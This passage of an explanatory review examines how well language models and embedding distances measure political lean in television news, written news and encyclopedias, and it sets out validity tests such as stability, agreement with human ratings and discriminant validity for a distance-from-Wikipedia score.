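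Automated measures of bias can also agree closely with human raters. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to rate transcripts from six American television channels in segments of about 800 words. They compared several measures with the average judgment of three trained raters on 250 segments.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
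|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 |
| Neural network trained to imitate GPT-4o | 0.92 |
| Gentzkow and colleagues' phrase-based measure | 0.82 |
| Model trained on phrases from Congress | 0.23 |

GPT-4o agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The model trained on Congress did well on congressional speeches (0.85), but much of what it learned didn't carry over to television. Rozado's 2025 comparison of outlets had more success with congressional phrases, probably because it added up counts over thousands of articles, while an 800-word segment contains very few of them.

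The neural network can estimate political lean from an embedding of 3,072 numbers, without the transcript itself, so the embedding must contain a great deal of information about lean. The network learned to extract this information by training on 86,131 rated segments. Cosine distance uses the same kind of numbers but no ratings. Its weakness may therefore be due less to the embeddings than to the lack of labels showing which differences between them are political.

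Results on written news are weaker. Kennedy and colleagues asked their nine models to label 12,000 articles from AllSides as left, centre or right, with equal numbers of each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched AllSides on 48% of articles, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The commercial models chose "centre" far too often. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on a separate set of news articles. GPT agreed most with the human labels overall, even without training examples, but systematic differences remained.

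Several things may explain the gap between television and written news. Segments from Fox News and MSNBC are often strongly partisan, which widens the range of opinions and makes a high correlation easier to reach. AllSides' reviewers may also be influenced by what they know about an outlet. If a left-wing outlet publishes a plain report, a reviewer might label it left while a model that uses only the text might label it centre, and the model wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

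Models may also give too much weight to an article's attitude towards its subject. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, estimated how much this attitude affects the article's political label, on a scale where left is 0, centre is 1 and right is 2. Going from a fairly negative to a fairly positive attitude towards Donald Trump moved human labels 0.135 to the right, an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. The same change moved GPT-4o-mini's labels by 0.255 and those of Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, by 0.316. A model could therefore rate a conservative outlet that criticises Trump, such as The Bulwark, even further left than human reviewers would. Training GPT-4o-mini on AllSides' labels reduced the effect to 0.158.

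The models also have political leanings. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found that the answers were closer to those of left-leaning parties, especially in larger models. To find out whether such leanings affect ratings of the news, Dutta and colleagues repeated their study with four other models, including Grok, which earlier research had described as conservative. The average and spread of the ratings differed between models, but the main differences between the channels remained.

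*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models to rate the neutrality of encyclopedia articles. The models gave the same rating only 24% of the time, but they were within one point 88% of the time, and every model rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. As with word embeddings, how the models rank sources seems more trustworthy than the exact scores they give, so researchers should use several models and compare outlets with each other.

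Asking a model about an outlet without showing it any articles is riskier, because the model may just repeat the outlet's reputation. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) reports that Yang and Menczer found a correlation of only 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings of outlets' credibility and those of experts. This result is about credibility, not political lean, but it is a reason for caution.

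Even a perfect rating of lean wouldn't measure bias. GPT-4o tends to rate articles that support social justice movements as Democratic even if they mention neither party, so the choice of subject can affect the rating. Haider and colleagues report lean rather than bias, because a bias score requires an unbiased reference point and they know of none that is generally available. They leave it to users to compare outlets or follow one outlet over time.

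### Testing a distance from Wikipedia

Li and colleagues offer a checklist for any measure of this kind. Researchers should first define what they want to measure, list what might be confused with it, and choose some clear examples. The table shows the main tests applied to an outlet's distance from Wikipedia.

| Test | Data needed | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Scores from resampled articles, repeated trainings and other reasonable settings | An outlet's score varies as much between versions as scores vary between outlets |
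| Agreement with independent ratings | Human ratings of several dozen outlets, converted into distance from the political centre | Outlets far from Wikipedia are not rated as more biased |
| Prediction from topic and style | Each outlet's mix of topics, sentence length, share of quotations and amount of text | These features predict most of the variation in the score |
| Added value | The same features and the human ratings | Adding the score hardly improves a prediction of the ratings |
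| Known groups | Outlets chosen in advance as clearly biased or clearly neutral | The two groups' scores overlap heavily |

Li and colleagues recommend measuring stability with an intraclass correlation that also falls when the overall level of the scores changes. They cite a rule of thumb that 0.75 is good and 0.90 excellent. In the earlier example of three outlets scored with vectors of 50 and 300 numbers, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.997, but the intraclass correlation is only 0.19. Scores with this pattern are acceptable for ranking outlets but not for setting a fixed threshold.

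Agreement with ratings requires many outlets, since even with 47 a correlation of 0.3 could mean almost no relationship.

The test of topic and style is a regression:

score = α + Σ γₖ Zₖ + ε

where the Zₖ are the features in the table. A large share of explained variance is a warning that the score measures these features instead of bias. But 20 features of pure noise would explain about 43% of the variance among 47 outlets by chance, so the researcher has to check the predictions on outlets that the regression hasn't used.

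To test for added value, the researcher predicts the human ratings instead:

rating = α + β score + Σ δₖ Zₖ + u

and compares the result with a regression that leaves out the score. If topic and style explain 40% of the variance in the ratings of new outlets and adding the distance raises this to 41%, the distance is nearly useless, however well it correlates with the ratings on its own. It is also a bad sign if β changes a lot when the researcher picks a slightly different set of features.

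The choice of known groups can make the last test too easy. Reuters and Daily Kos differ in style as well as bias, so almost any measure would separate them. A harder test would compare neutral tabloids with slanted broadsheets. If the tabloids were further from Wikipedia, the score would be measuring style.

Li and colleagues also suggest checking whether a score predicts something outside the text, and whether it wrongly predicts something unrelated. For example, an outlet's distance from Wikipedia might predict how one-sided its readers' politics are, but it shouldn't predict how many of them own dogs.

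Few measures would pass all these tests. Li and colleagues assessed the 17 papers in their review on seven kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition of the concept | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Expert or informal check of the content | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Agreement with an independent measure | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Distinctness from topic, style and similar factors | 0 | 11 | 6 |
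| Prediction of outside outcomes | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Control of confounding factors | 0 | 14 | 3 |

Most of the papers showed that their results were reliable, but none fully showed discriminant validity (the fifth row). Of the four papers on political bias or ideology in the news, two had partial evidence of discriminant validity and two had none. Three of the four defined bias using existing labels or ratings of outlets.

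The criteria are strict, and Li and colleagues judged the papers only on what they reported. They don't report whether a second person would have assessed the papers the same way, though they recommend such a check for future reviews. Several of the papers present collections of human labels instead of distances between vectors, so the review doesn't show how often distances fail. But a distance from Wikipedia would need the missing evidence, because news and encyclopedia articles are different genres.
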